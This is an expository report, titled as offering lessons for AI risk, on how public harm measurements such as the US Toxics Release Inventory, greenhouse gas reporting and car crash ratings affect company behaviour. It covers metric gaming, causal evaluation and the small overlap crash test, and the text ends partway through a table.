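# When published measurements of harm change company behaviour: lessons for AI risk

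## How publishing a measurement can change what a company does

Governments, insurers, researchers and campaigners publish measurements of the harm companies cause. American factories have to report how many pounds of toxic chemicals they release. Testing bodies crash new cars and score how well each model protects the people inside. Researchers have counted how often commercial face-analysis software makes mistakes on darker and on lighter skin, and outside groups now rank AI developers on safety. The people who publish these measurements usually hope that companies with bad results will reduce the harm. Some companies have done so, some have improved the number but left the harm roughly where it was, and some have done nothing.

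A harm metric is a numerical measure of the harm, or risk of harm, that a company's product or activity causes. Disclosure means making that measure public, whether a law requires it, the company chooses to do it or an outsider does the measuring. The narrower term "targeted transparency" refers to rules that require companies to publish standardised facts to reduce a specific risk. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, distinguish it from freedom-of-information laws, which open government files as an end in itself, and trace it back at least to the American food and drug law of 1906. It is a light form of regulation because the rule sets what a company must publish, how often and in what form, but doesn't limit the harm itself, so a company can report a high level of harm, change nothing and still comply.

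### The action cycle

So whatever force a published number has must come from what people do with it. Fung, Graham and Weil, in *Full Disclosure* (2007), compared eighteen transparency policies and described the chain that a successful one completes, which they call the action cycle:

1. The company, or someone measuring it, publishes the number.
2. People who could use the number see it and understand it.
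3. They change what they do: they buy something else, sell their shares, protest.
4. The company notices the change and works out the reason for it.
5. The company responds by reducing the harm.

The process that leads from publishing a measurement to changing a company's behaviour can fail at any step. American employers must post safety sheets on the hazardous chemicals their workers handle, but in one study workers understood only about 60% of the sheets' contents. Even workers who understand a sheet may not benefit much, since many find it daunting to change jobs or to persuade a manager to use a different chemical. Fung and colleagues argue that people use new information when it helps with something they already want, reaches them when they are making a choice and takes little effort to understand. A fuel economy sticker on a car in the showroom meets all these conditions, while a technical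 report on a neighbourhood's pollution, which a home buyer would have to go and find, meets few.

Companies misread signals too. A cereal maker whose sugary brands are losing sales may blame a rival's advertising when shoppers are avoiding the sugar listed on the label. A carmaker that reads the signal correctly may still need three or four years to bring out a new design. Some disclosures come after the decision they might have influenced. American law, for example, requires sixty days' notice before a large plant closes, but the employer has decided to close it long before giving notice.

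Fung and colleagues distinguish a policy that has effects from one that is effective. If nutrition labels led shoppers to choose biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, the labels would have changed behaviour without improving heart health. Fung and colleagues assessed eight American policies, which they picked because researchers had studied them well. They rated three as highly effective (corporate financial reporting, Los Angeles's hygiene grades for restaurants, and mortgage lending disclosure), three as moderately effective and two as ineffective. Because of how the policies were picked, and because the evidence dates from before 2007, these ratings are weak evidence of how often disclosure works in general.

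### Five routes of pressure

The evidence that buyers respond to unfavourable measurements is patchy. *Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014) reviewed the research and found that most studies of calorie labels detect a modest effect on what customers order, or none. For energy labels on appliances, the evidence that shoppers respond is also weak, but the evidence that manufacturers do is much stronger. In the European Union so many appliances reached the top grade, A, that regulators had to add A+ and A++ above it.

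Investors can punish a company faster than shoppers can. In 2006 KLD, a firm that rates companies' social and environmental conduct, downgraded Coca-Cola over its labour and environmental practices in the developing world. The pension fund TIAA-CREF, which used KLD's ratings to choose shares for one of its funds, then sold more than $50 million of Coca-Cola stock, a small fraction of the company's market value (Chatterji and Toffel, 2007, *Shamed and Able*). Matsumura, Prakash and Vera-Muñoz (2014), cited in *Governance Externalities of Climate Related Disclosures*, estimated that across companies that disclosed their carbon emissions, market value was about $212,000 lower for every additional thousand metric tons. A lower valuation gives managers a reason to cut emissions, but the estimate does not show that they did.

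Neighbours and the local press matter most where the harm is local. Several American states have made oil and gas companies disclose information about their fracking wells (fracking forces fluid into rock to release the fuel). Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure*, found that surface water contamination from fracking fell by 9% to 14% after the disclosure rules took effect, with no significant drop in drilling. The improvement was largest in places with stronger local media and more civic activism and protest, as one would expect if public pressure caused it.

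Regulators can attach consequences to published data even if the public barely reads it. American banks must disclose their mortgage lending by the race, sex and income of borrowers and by neighbourhood. Few mortgage shoppers look at the data, but a bank that wants to merge with another must meet federal requirements on lending to its community. Fung and colleagues report that executives become highly sensitive to their lending record at that point. Community groups have also used the data to build public cases against particular banks and to negotiate better terms.

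Finally, published measurements can lead managers to act before anyone complains. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, studied an American programme that requires thousands of industrial facilities to measure and publish their greenhouse gas emissions, and found that the facilities cut emissions by 7.9% after disclosure. Managers were using the published data to compare their plants with better-performing ones. Tomar had instead expected investors, environmental groups and regulators to be pressing the plants directly, according to SMU's *Emissions Disclosures by U.S. Manufacturers Shows Reductions* (2020). Measurement without publication seems to have produced no reduction, so the managers apparently needed to see other plants' figures as well as their own. Concern about future legislation appears to have motivated them, so regulators had an indirect influence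 too.

Loewenstein and colleagues call this kind of anticipation the telltale heart effect, after the Poe story in which a murderer confesses because he imagines the police can hear his victim's heartbeat. They suspect that sellers overestimate how closely the public is watching. One study they review compared five fast-food chains that had outlets in areas requiring calorie labels with four chains in areas without that requirement. The chains under labelling laws added more healthy main dishes, but the average calorie content of main dishes changed similarly in both groups, presumably because the highest-calorie dishes gained calories. Loewenstein and colleagues leave open whether managers who are acting on an exaggerated fear may also relax once they learn how few customers read the labels.

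### A real fix or a cosmetic one

A company under pressure to improve a published number can do so by reducing the harm or by gaming, which means improving the number without a matching reduction in harm. A reported reduction (a fall in the number) can therefore differ from a real reduction (a fall in the harm itself). For example, some factories have cut their reported toxic releases by changing how they estimated them.

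The greenhouse gas programme that Tomar studied covers facilities that emit more than 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year. Lavender Yang, Pierre Jinghong Liang and a co-author, in work that the Niskanen Center has presented, compared power plants that had to report with plants that did not. The reporting plants cut their emission rates by 7%, but the reduction disappeared at the level of the whole company, because companies that owned both kinds of plant shifted emissions to the ones that did not have to report. Every reported figure could therefore be accurate without any benefit to the atmosphere. This is also a reason for some caution about Tomar's 7.9%, which measures the change at facilities rather than at the companies that own them.

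In a simple model, a bad published number costs a company L in lost sales, a lower share price, trouble with regulators and embarrassment. A real fix costs C. A cosmetic fix costs g, plus a penalty P if somebody catches it, which happens with probability d, so its expected cost is g + dP. If either fix would eliminate L, the company chooses the cheapest of doing nothing, making the real fix and making the cosmetic one. It therefore makes the real fix only if C is less than both L and g + dP.

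Take L = 10, C = 6, g = 1 and P = 20, in millions of dollars, say.

| Chance of catching the cosmetic fix (d) | Do nothing (L) | Real fix (C) | Cosmetic fix (g + dP) | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 6 | 3 | Cosmetic fix |
| 0.25 | 10 | 6 | 6 | Tie between the fixes |
| 0.4 | 10 | 6 | 9 | Real fix |

The company prefers the real fix to the cosmetic one once d, the chance of being caught, exceeds (C − g)/P, here 0.25. This threshold doesn't depend on L, the loss from bad publicity, so more publicity without more checking leads to more gaming. Even if campaigners raised L from 10 to 100, at d = 0.1 the company would still choose the cosmetic fix, which costs 3, over the real fix, which costs 6. Checking also fails without enough publicity. If L is only 5 and d is 0.4, the company does nothing, because that costs 5, while the real fix costs 6 and the cosmetic fix costs 9. Cheaper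 repairs help with both problems. At C = 2, the company chooses the real fix even when d is 0.1.

This is why measurement by a body that the company neither controls nor chooses is important: it raises d. A large P is not enough on its own. Fung and colleagues point out that American law sets substantial fines for failing to report toxic releases but that, when they wrote, no system existed for auditing the figures. Much gaming is also legal. A company that switches to a more flattering estimation method, or moves production to a plant below the reporting threshold, may face no fine, and then P is only whatever embarrassment follows.

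The model's most obvious omission is that managers have to guess L and d. The telltale heart effect amounts to guessing L too high.

### Did publication cause the fall?

If a government starts publishing factory emissions and they fall 30% in five years, the fall may have nothing to do with publication. Cleaner technology may have become cheaper, another law may have taken effect, or a recession may have cut production. Regression to the mean can also contribute, because companies that look worst in one year have often had an unusually bad year and tend to look better the next, even without publication.

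Researchers can estimate what would have happened without the disclosure by using a comparison group of similar companies or products that it did not affect. If the companies with published figures went from 100 tons to 70 while similar companies without them went from 100 to 80, then 20 of the 30 tons would probably have gone anyway, and the estimated effect of publication is the other 10. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the disclosure. Researchers cannot check this directly, but they can check that the trends matched beforehand.

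In 2001 and 2003, KLD extended its environmental ratings to all the members of larger stock market indexes. The newly rated companies had no say in this, and KLD had not picked them for their conduct, so they were well suited to a comparison with companies that KLD never rated. Chatterji and Toffel made that comparison, following 653 companies from 1999 to 2004. Companies whose first rating was poor later cut their reported toxic emissions by 0.64 log points more than the unrated companies did. That implies a relative fall of nearly half, but the percentage is rough because the method gives a lot of weight to companies with very small emissions.

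The companies reported their own emissions, so some of the fall could have been only on paper. But the poorly rated companies also incurred penalties for breaking environmental law at a rate about 43% below what the comparison group's trend implied, and penalties are harder for a company to manipulate. *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure* measured salt in rivers and streams, so it did not have to rely on anything the drillers filed.

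Almost all of the response that Chatterji and Toffel found came from companies that polluted more per dollar of revenue than was typical in their industry, and so probably still had cheap improvements to make. Among cleaner companies, a poor rating made no detectable difference. This is what the model predicts if C is low for the first group and high for the second. Regression to the mean is also less of a worry here, because the study compared dirty companies that KLD rated with dirty companies that it did not. The check on earlier trends is limited, because it covers only the change from 1999 to 2000, and for penalties the trends matched only after the researchers dropped seven outlying companies. The comparison will also understate the effect if unrated companies clean up because they expect to be rated next or because a rated rival has improved, and no statistical check removes this problem.

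A favourable rating can also lead companies to behave worse. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes companies that gave less after a rating identified them as generous. The researchers showed that these companies had given more than others for many years before the rating existed, so the drop is unlikely to be a return to normal after a run of unusually generous years. They suspect that managers disliked the extra scrutiny, and that a reputation for generosity displeased shareholders who wanted profit put first.

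### When disclosure is the wrong tool

Weil and colleagues, who developed the action cycle, say that governments should look for an alternative to disclosure when no agreed metric exists, when nobody can communicate the risk clearly, or when the responsible agency lacks the capacity to design and oversee the system.

Parents, teachers and officials disagree about whether test scores measure a good school, so a published score has limited authority with any of them. The standard example of a warning about an unclear risk is the colour-coded terrorism alert that the United States introduced in 2002. When the government raised the level, people did not know what sort of attack to expect, where it might happen or what they should do. American trade unions illustrate the problem of limited enforcement capacity. They have to publish their finances, but for years the Department of Labor checked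 the accuracy of only a small share of the reports and imposed modest penalties, and many unions filed late or left things out.

Fung and colleagues add that disclosure cannot do much when companies have no practical way to reduce the harm, for instance when a chemical has no safer substitute. They also consider it unsuitable when uneven results are unacceptable, since some companies will respond to a bad number and others will not. Congress banned leaded petrol instead of requiring labels because lead can cause serious neurological damage in children, and leaving the choice to drivers and filling stations would have left some communities breathing more lead than others.

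## Toxic releases from American factories

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas that killed thousands of people and injured hundreds of thousands. Two years later the US Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of the toxic chemicals that individual plants release into air, water and land. ALL4 (2026), an environmental consultancy, describes the inventory as an attempt to give companies an incentive to improve by making the information public. The statute's purposes, as quoted by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), also include using the data to help researchers and government agencies and to aid the development of regulations.

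A plant in a covered industry must report if it has at least ten full-time employees and makes or uses more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical in a year. The threshold depends on the chemical and on what the plant does with it. Lion Technology's *From US EPA: Updated 2023 Toxics Release Inventory Data* (2024) gives 25,000, 10,000 and 100 pounds as examples. The list began with over 300 substances in 1987 and had passed 600 by 1995. In February 2026, EPA added another of the synthetic chemicals known as PFAS, with first reports due in July 2027, according to Water Online's *EPA Expands Toxic Chemical Reporting, Strengthening Transparency On PFAS Pollution* (2026).

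The companies report their own releases, and the law lets them estimate the amounts instead of measuring them. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, describes the data as full of errors. Some plants reported a total smaller than the sum of their own figures for air, water and land. EPA offered no assurance of quality until the 1996 reporting year, and its quality surveys covered only about 50 plants. Researchers widely regard the first year's figures, for 1987, as unreliable, so most comparisons start in 1988. The headline total also counts a pound of a mildly toxic chemical the same as a pound of a very toxic one.

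### The fall in reported releases

Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994. They fell by over 50% in 22 states and rose in only three states and the District of Columbia. In 1996, EPA told the Clinton administration that the programme was widely acknowledged as one of the country's most cost-effective tools for protecting health and the environment.

Nobody tracked toxic emissions nationally before 1987, so researchers can't check whether releases were already falling. The law also covered the whole country at once, which leaves no obvious comparison group of similar large plants that it didn't cover. Other policies may also have affected releases. Congress tightened the rules on ordinary air pollutants in 1990. Under a voluntary scheme called 33/50, companies agreed to cut their releases of certain listed chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995.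 That scheme used the inventory's data, so its results could count as an indirect effect of disclosure, but that is different from companies responding to bad publicity.

Many early researchers assumed that disclosure had worked and tried to explain how. Most favoured the stock market as the mechanism.

### Did investors punish the polluters?

Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, examined how the media and the stock market reacted to the inventory. According to Bui, Hamilton and Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the shares of publicly traded companies in the inventory did significantly worse than expected on the day EPA released the data. Konar and Cohen also found that the companies whose share prices fell most that day later cut their emissions more than others in their industries did.

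Both papers rely on the event study, a method for estimating how much a piece of news changed what a company is worth. The researcher takes daily share returns from a period before the news and works out how the company's shares usually move with the market. The abnormal return on the day of the news is the gap between what the shares did and what that relationship predicts:

AR = r − (a + b × m)

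Here r is the return on the company's shares that day and m is the return on the whole market. The numbers a and b come from the earlier period, and b is how strongly the shares usually follow the market. Suppose a is 0 and b is 1.2. If the market rises by 0.5%, the shares should rise by 0.6%. If they fall by 0.3% instead, the abnormal return is −0.9%, a loss of $9 million for a company worth $1 billion.

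Share prices move for many reasons, so one company's abnormal return means little. Researchers average over many companies and expect the unrelated movements to cancel out. If each company's abnormal return has variance s² and the N companies move independently, averaging reduces the variance to s²/N.

Bui noticed that the companies in these studies can't be independent, because EPA publishes everyone's figures on the same day. Anything else that happens that day hits many of them together. In 1990, for instance, the announcement fell on the day that OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, announced a price increase, and oil companies' shares did better than the model predicted. If c is the typical correlation between two companies' abnormal returns, the variance of the average becomes

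(s²/N) × (1 + (N − 1) × c)

Correlation between companies' returns could make one of Bui's results statistically insignificant. For the first announcement, on June 19, 1989, the oil companies in the inventory had an average abnormal return of about −0.7%. The standard error was 0.3%, assuming independent returns, so the loss looks significant. But Bui had about 50 such companies in the sample each year. A correlation of only 0.1 (an illustrative value, and not a high one for companies that all depend on the oil price) would multiply the variance by 5.9 and the standard error by about 2.4, to 0.73%, which is larger than the average loss.

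To get round the problem, Bui treated all the reporting companies as a single portfolio and looked at the five trading days around each annual announcement. Only four of the 50 days had returns significantly different from zero at the 5% level, and on two of those the portfolio rose. Oil companies that did not have to report showed the same pattern. Sorting companies by whether their releases had gone up or down made no difference either.

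This is a serious objection to the claim that the announcements moved share prices, though Bui repeated the analysis only for oil companies, and the portfolio method has limited power to detect a small loss. The objection also doesn't directly address Konar and Cohen's finding about later emissions, which compares companies within an industry. That finding has its own weakness, because the companies whose shares fell most may have had the most low-cost reductions left to make, in which case they would have cut emissions more regardless of what investors did.

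Other evidence on markets is mixed. According to Bui, Khanna and colleagues found that investors in chemical companies reacted to repeated announcements once they could compare a company's record over time. Companies that lost value then reduced their on-site releases, but they also sent more waste off site, where it may still do harm. In Massachusetts, Bui and a co-author found no significant effect of reported releases on house prices, so buyers there apparently either didn't know the figures or didn't care much about them.

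In *How Firms Respond to Mandatory Information Disclosure*, Doshi, Dowell and Toffel (2013) found that plants improved faster if they were near their company's headquarters or had sister plants close by, especially in the same industry. Plants belonging to private companies outperformed those belonging to public ones, the opposite of what one would expect if share prices had been the main source of pressure. The advantage of nearby sister plants fits better with managers learning from one another how to cut releases.

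### What cleaned up the refineries

Bui also asked why releases fell at all. Oil refineries suited this question because there are few of them, their technology is well understood, and they have little scope to swap a listed chemical for an unlisted one, since crude oil makes up over 90% of their inputs. Between 1988 and 1995 their toxic releases to air fell by about 40%, or some 42 million pounds. Releases to water rose by about 54%, but from a much lower level, so the increase was under 3 million pounds.

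Refineries' reported releases fell even though they produced more. National output rose from 14.6 million barrels a day in 1987 to 16.0 million in 1995, and the mix shifted towards petrol and jet fuel, which are associated with higher releases. Bui also checked census records of what refineries bought and found that between 1987 and 1992 the average plant used more of three groups of toxic inputs, including sulphuric acid, while reported releases of the same chemicals fell. Bui concludes that the improvement was real. It probably was, but the release figures are the refineries' own estimates, so these checks can't rule out that some refineries changed how they made those estimates.

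Ordinary air pollution law explains part of the improvement. Counties that fail national standards for common pollutants such as sulphur dioxide and soot impose much stricter rules on industry, often including specific control equipment. The inventory does not affect whether a county fails. After adjusting for how dirty each refinery had been at the start, Bui found that refineries in failing counties released 2.6 pounds less toxic waste a year per barrel of daily capacity than refineries elsewhere, a difference of about 30% of the 8.7-pound average. Refineries that spent more on running their conventional air pollution controls also had lower toxic air releases. Presumably equipment that captures a regulated pollutant captures some toxic ones too.

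State governments explain another part. By 2004 about 35 states had added their own right-to-know laws. Refineries in states that added only more reporting, technical advice, education or grants were no cleaner than refineries in states that added nothing. But some states set numerical targets for cutting releases of the listed chemicals by 10% to 70%, and after that their refineries released 10 to 14 pounds less per barrel of daily capacity.

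That estimate is larger than the average refinery's total releases. This is possible only because refineries in the target-setting states started with much higher releases, at 53 pounds compared with 32 in states that added nothing. Bui adjusted for the starting level, but regression to the mean may still inflate the estimate, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

 so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

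Bui thinks disclosure worked mainly by giving state regulators figures on which to base targets, which then changed what refineries did. In the action cycle, the users of the figures were therefore regulators, as the statute's drafters had anticipated. Bui allows that disclosure may also have contributed directly, but does not say what share of the fall came from each cause.

### A plant that reports zero

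Even when every plant reports accurately, the inventory can exaggerate a reduction, because a plant that drops below the threshold for a chemical stops reporting it. EPA warns users that plants may therefore be handling chemicals that do not appear in the data. The threshold applies to the amount a plant makes or uses, while the published figure is the amount it releases. If a plant has to report a solvent when it processes more than 25,000 pounds a year, and it releases a tenth of what it processes, then falling just below the threshold removes about 2,500 pounds of releases from the data, even though the plant still releases nearly that much.

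| | Solvent processed (lb) | Actual release (lb) | Published release (lb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 26,000 | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| Year 2 | 24,500 | 2,450 | No report, counted as 0 |

The real reduction is 150 pounds, or about 6%, but the reported reduction is 2,600 pounds, or 100%. A slightly worse year for sales would be enough to cause this, without any deception by the plant. A manager who wanted to get off the list could also aim for 24,500 pounds.

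*What do we really know?* (Bennear, 2008) found that non-reporting below the thresholds may account for up to 40% of the decline in Massachusetts's reported releases. If reported releases had fallen from 100 to 50, then up to 20 of the missing 50 could still have been going into the environment. The 40% is an upper estimate for one state, and even at that level non-reporting would not explain most of the decline. When Bennear sorted plants into quarters from cleanest to dirtiest, ignoring the thresholds could also put them in the wrong quarter up to 45% of the time, which is a problem for anyone using the inventory to decide which local plant to complain about.

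### Checking the reports against the air

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared plants' reported air emissions with concentrations recorded by EPA monitors. When plants reported large drops, the monitors did not always record similar ones. A monitor picks up pollution from every source nearby, including traffic and plants too small to report, so a mismatch doesn't prove that any particular plant filed a false figure. But across many places, real reductions as large as those reported should show up in the monitor readings.

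De Marchi and Hamilton also tried a test that accountants use to look for invented numbers. In many collections of naturally varying figures, the first digit is 1 about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5% of the time. This pattern is called Benford's law, and people who guess or make numbers up tend not to reproduce it. Where first digits in the monitor readings became steadily rarer from 1 to 9, they expected the same pattern in the plants' reports. The reports for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not show it. They infer that plants were not estimating these emissions accurately. The test can't distinguish a lie from an estimate that a plant copied from the year before.

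Independent measurements can also show how much danger a factory's neighbours are in, which is hard to work out from the pounds it releases each year. In August 2026 the Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an American watchdog group, measured ethylene oxide, a cancer-causing gas, at three residential sites in Port Neches and Groves, Texas. The five-day averages were 172, 75 and 50 parts per trillion. EPA treats a lifetime cancer risk above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, which for ethylene oxide corresponds to 11 parts per trillion. University and industry scientists ran continuous analysers at the most polluted site and got readings similar to those from the group's canisters. Five days is a short period from which to judge a lifetime's exposure, and the measurements don't test whether any plant reported its releases accurately to the inventory.

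Governments can do some of this translation themselves. *Information Disclosure Policy* (Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, 2010) found that state efforts to process the inventory data into something people could use reduced health risks more than efforts to pass on the raw data. EPA has long published its own estimates of cancer risk from air pollution, which communities have used to hold polluters to account, but *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* (Mulkey, 2026) reported that the estimates were missing in 2026. The inventory was still running, so residents could look up what a plant had reported releasing, but they no longer had EPA's estimates of the cancer risk.

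### Recent figures

The latest full *TRI National Analysis* on EPA's website in January 2026 was for 2023. It covers 21,669 facilities, which together released 3.3 billion pounds of listed chemicals that year. About two-thirds of this was land disposal, largely by metal mines. Total releases were 21% lower than ten years earlier, and air releases were 32% lower. From 1998 to 2023, releases fell by 54%, according to EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025).

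More recently, reported releases rose from 3.05 billion pounds in 2021 to 3.28 billion in 2022 and 3.35 billion in 2023 (Borst, 2025, *EPA: Chemical pollution climbed in first years of Biden's term*). Natural gas processing plants did not have to report before 2022, so wider coverage may account for some of the rise.

Electric utilities accounted for 138 million of the 245 million pounds by which air releases fell over the ten years. Power stations report to the inventory only if they burn coal or oil, so a station that switches to gas disappears from the data. Its emissions of the acids that dominated the decline probably do fall sharply, but cheap gas and air pollution law are more likely reasons for the switch than a bad entry in the inventory.

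### Greenhouse gases, a second inventory

The greenhouse gas programme that Tomar studied has collected reports since 2010 and covers more than 8,000 facilities and suppliers in 47 categories, including power plants, refineries and chemical works. Researchers have had better comparisons here, but their results are mixed. Tomar found that facilities cut emissions, while the power plant study found no cut across the company as a whole. The raw trend doesn't help in choosing between these findings. Reported emissions have declined since 2011, to 2.69 billion metric tons in 2024, but EPA attributes this largely to the power sector's move away from coal, as Environmental Integrity Project's *EIP Releases 2024 Industrial Greenhouse Gas Data After Trump Halts Reporting Program* notes.

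In September 2025 EPA proposed to end most of its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. Forty-six of the 47 categories would stop reporting after the 2024 figures (EPA fact sheet, 2026). Only petroleum and natural gas would remain, and reporting there would pause until 2034 (SBA Office of Advocacy, *EPA Proposes to Repeal Most Greenhouse Gas Reporting Requirements*, 2025). EPA argued that the programme cost a lot and had little regulatory value, and estimated that ending most of it would save business up to $2.4 billion a year (Beveridge & Diamond, *EPA Proposes to Eliminate Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program*).

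Many of the companies that would no longer have had to report asked EPA to keep at least part of the programme. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*, they use the data to comply with foreign governments' rules and to show customers that their products are relatively low in carbon. Oil and gas companies were among those defending the programme in public, but *Inside the struggle to dismantle America's greenhouse gas data* (2026) reports that the industry spent more than a year privately pressing EPA to weaken the rules for estimating methane. One consultant had predicted that the newer method would raise some companies' reported methane by four to ten times.

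EPA has so far mostly delayed greenhouse gas reporting rather than repealed it. In February 2026, EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline for 2025 emissions from March 31 to October 30 and left the rest of the proposal for later. The delay affected about 8,200 emitters, according to *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026). In July the repeal was still not final, and EPA had listed a further rule that appeared to postpone the deadline again. New York has set up its own reporting programme, with first reports due in June 2027, but some other states' rules refer to the federal ones and could lapse with them.

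EPA stopped publishing the data while companies were still legally required to report it. It did not release the 2024 figures in autumn 2025, when it normally would have, and the Environmental Integrity Project had to obtain them through a freedom of information request and publish them itself. If Tomar is right that managers cut emissions because they could compare their plants with others, a programme that collects the figures without publishing them loses most of its effect, while costing the companies that report nearly as much.

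## Crash test ratings for cars

Outsiders can check crash protection more easily than toxic releases, which factories estimate themselves, because anyone with enough money can buy a car and run it into a barrier. Three large programmes do this and publish the results. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ran its first tests in 1978 for what became the New Car Assessment Program. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by American car insurers, began rating cars in 1995. Euro NCAP, backed by European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, published its first results in 1997.

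Joan Claybrook, who ran NHTSA in the late 1970s, described the American programme's origins in a speech published by NRSPP, an Australian road safety partnership. The president of General Motors had admitted to her that the company tested its cars at only 31 mph to check they met the 30 mph legal standard. Raising the standard was politically impossible at the time, so NHTSA crashed cars at 35 mph and published the results by make and model. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so the cars had to absorb 36% more energy than at 30 mph.

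By Claybrook's account, she warned Japanese makers over lunch, before the first release of results, that their small cars had done badly. By the 1979 press conference, they had statements ready about the improvements they were making, so they had responded before any buyer saw the figures. American makers complained to the transport secretary. Claybrook gave this account while accepting an award for the work, so it may be flattering.

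### From a crash to a rating

| | US government | IIHS | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Federal government | Car insurers | Member organisations, or the carmaker if it nominates the model |
| Where the cars come from | Dealers | Dealers | Dealers, factories or random picks from production |
| Original frontal test | Full width of the car, 35 mph | 40% of the width, 40 mph | 40% of the width, 40 mph |
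| Published result | One to five stars | Good, acceptable, marginal or poor | Stars, at first up to four and now up to five |

GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a review by the US Congress's audit office, describes how NHTSA turned frontal crash test results into star ratings. Belted dummies the size of an average man sat in both front seats, with sensors recording the forces on the head and chest. NHTSA converted each reading into a probability of serious injury, using data on how force injures the human body, and then combined the two probabilities. For example, if the chance of serious injury was 8% for the head and 5% for the chest, and the two were independent, the chance of at least one serious injury was 1 − (0.92 × 0.95), or 12.6%. Cars with a lower combined probability got more stars.

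According to IIHS's *About our tests*, its engineers read the dummy's sensors, but they also measure how far the structure has pushed into the space where people sit, and they smear greasepaint on the dummy's head and legs to see what they hit. A head that narrowly misses the dashboard produces a harmless reading, but a slightly taller driver might hit it. NHTSA preferred to avoid such observations because it thought they made ratings more subjective, and many carmakers agreed.

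Frontal crash ratings are comparable only between cars of similar weight. The test drives a car into a fixed barrier, which is roughly like hitting an identical car, so a light car with a top rating may protect its driver less well than a heavy car with the same rating.

The programmes are not completely independent of the industry. Under Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Specification, Sponsorship, Testing and Retesting Protocol*, whoever nominates a model pays for the tests and for publication, and carmakers often nominate their own. As safeguards, Euro NCAP decides how to select the cars and independent laboratories crash them, according to its *Car safety testing*. For some tests, IIHS lets carmakers submit their own results for verification, depending on the maker's track record and the model's history.

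### Euro NCAP's first round

Before 1997 European carmakers had to pass basic legal crash tests, but nobody published the results. On February 4, 1997, Euro NCAP released ratings for seven small cars. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo earned three stars out of four, four other models earned two, and the popular Rover 100 earned one (Global NCAP, *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*, 2017). The Rover went off sale a few months later (AA, *Euro NCAP*).

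Carmakers attacked the tests, saying that no car could earn four stars and that to pass they would have to build cars like battering rams (AA, *AA celebrates 20 years of Euro NCAP*, 2017). Five months later the Volvo S40 earned four stars, the only one of 13 family cars in its round to do so (Euro NCAP results sheet, 1997). This refuted the claim that four stars were impossible, but it is not evidence that the ratings had changed the S40, because five months is far too short a time to design a car.

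Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20* reports that Renault made safety a priority after its Laguna earned a disappointing three stars. The next Laguna was the first car to earn Euro NCAP's new fifth star, in June 2001. According to the European Commission, some people then suggested that five stars were too demanding for a very small car, until the Renault Modus earned them in November 2004.

### The small overlap test

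By 2012 almost every new car in the United States earned a good rating in IIHS's original frontal test, but people in those cars were still dying in frontal crashes. IIHS found that about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured the driver were small overlap crashes, in which only the front corner of the car hits something, such as a tree, a pole or another car.

A car's main crush zone, the part of the front end that crumples to absorb energy, sits in the middle half of its width. A corner impact misses most of it, so the force goes into the front wheel and suspension and can drive the wheel back into the driver's footwell. The driver moves sideways as well as forwards, and may slide past the airbag.

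In IIHS's new test, a car hit a rigid barrier at 40 mph, with the barrier overlapping 25% of the car's width on the driver's side. Only about 10% of the first vehicles tested earned a good rating and 40% were rated poor, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). By June 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating (IIHS, *Small overlap gap*, 2016).

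Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues (2014), in *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance*, examined what the engineers had done. They found three approaches:

- Strengthening the compartment around the occupants, so that it keeps its shape. Every redesign did this.
- Changing the structure beneath the front wings so that it absorbs some of the energy.
- Adding parts that catch the barrier and push the car sideways, so that it glances off instead of stopping dead.

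In eight models compared before and after a redesign, the structure intruded 6 to 45 cm less into the cabin afterwards. The models with the most changes improved the most.

The fixes had side effects. A stiffer compartment makes the car slow down more abruptly, which puts more load on the person inside. A car that glances off the barrier slows down less, but throws the driver further towards the door. In three cases the makers had not adjusted the belts and airbags enough to compensate, and the risk of injury to the dummy was higher after the redesign. A programme that scored only the structure would have rated those cars as improved.

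### The passenger's side

IIHS had always tested the driver's side, because every car in a crash has a driver but many have no front passenger. Its engineers then noticed that some cars had new reinforcements only on that side. For *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*, Mays (2015) asked the major carmakers whether they had done this. Honda said it designed both sides to the same target, Toyota declined to comment, saying the information was proprietary, and GM, Nissan and Ford did not reply.

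In 2016 IIHS ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that all had good driver-side ratings.

| Model | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
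| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

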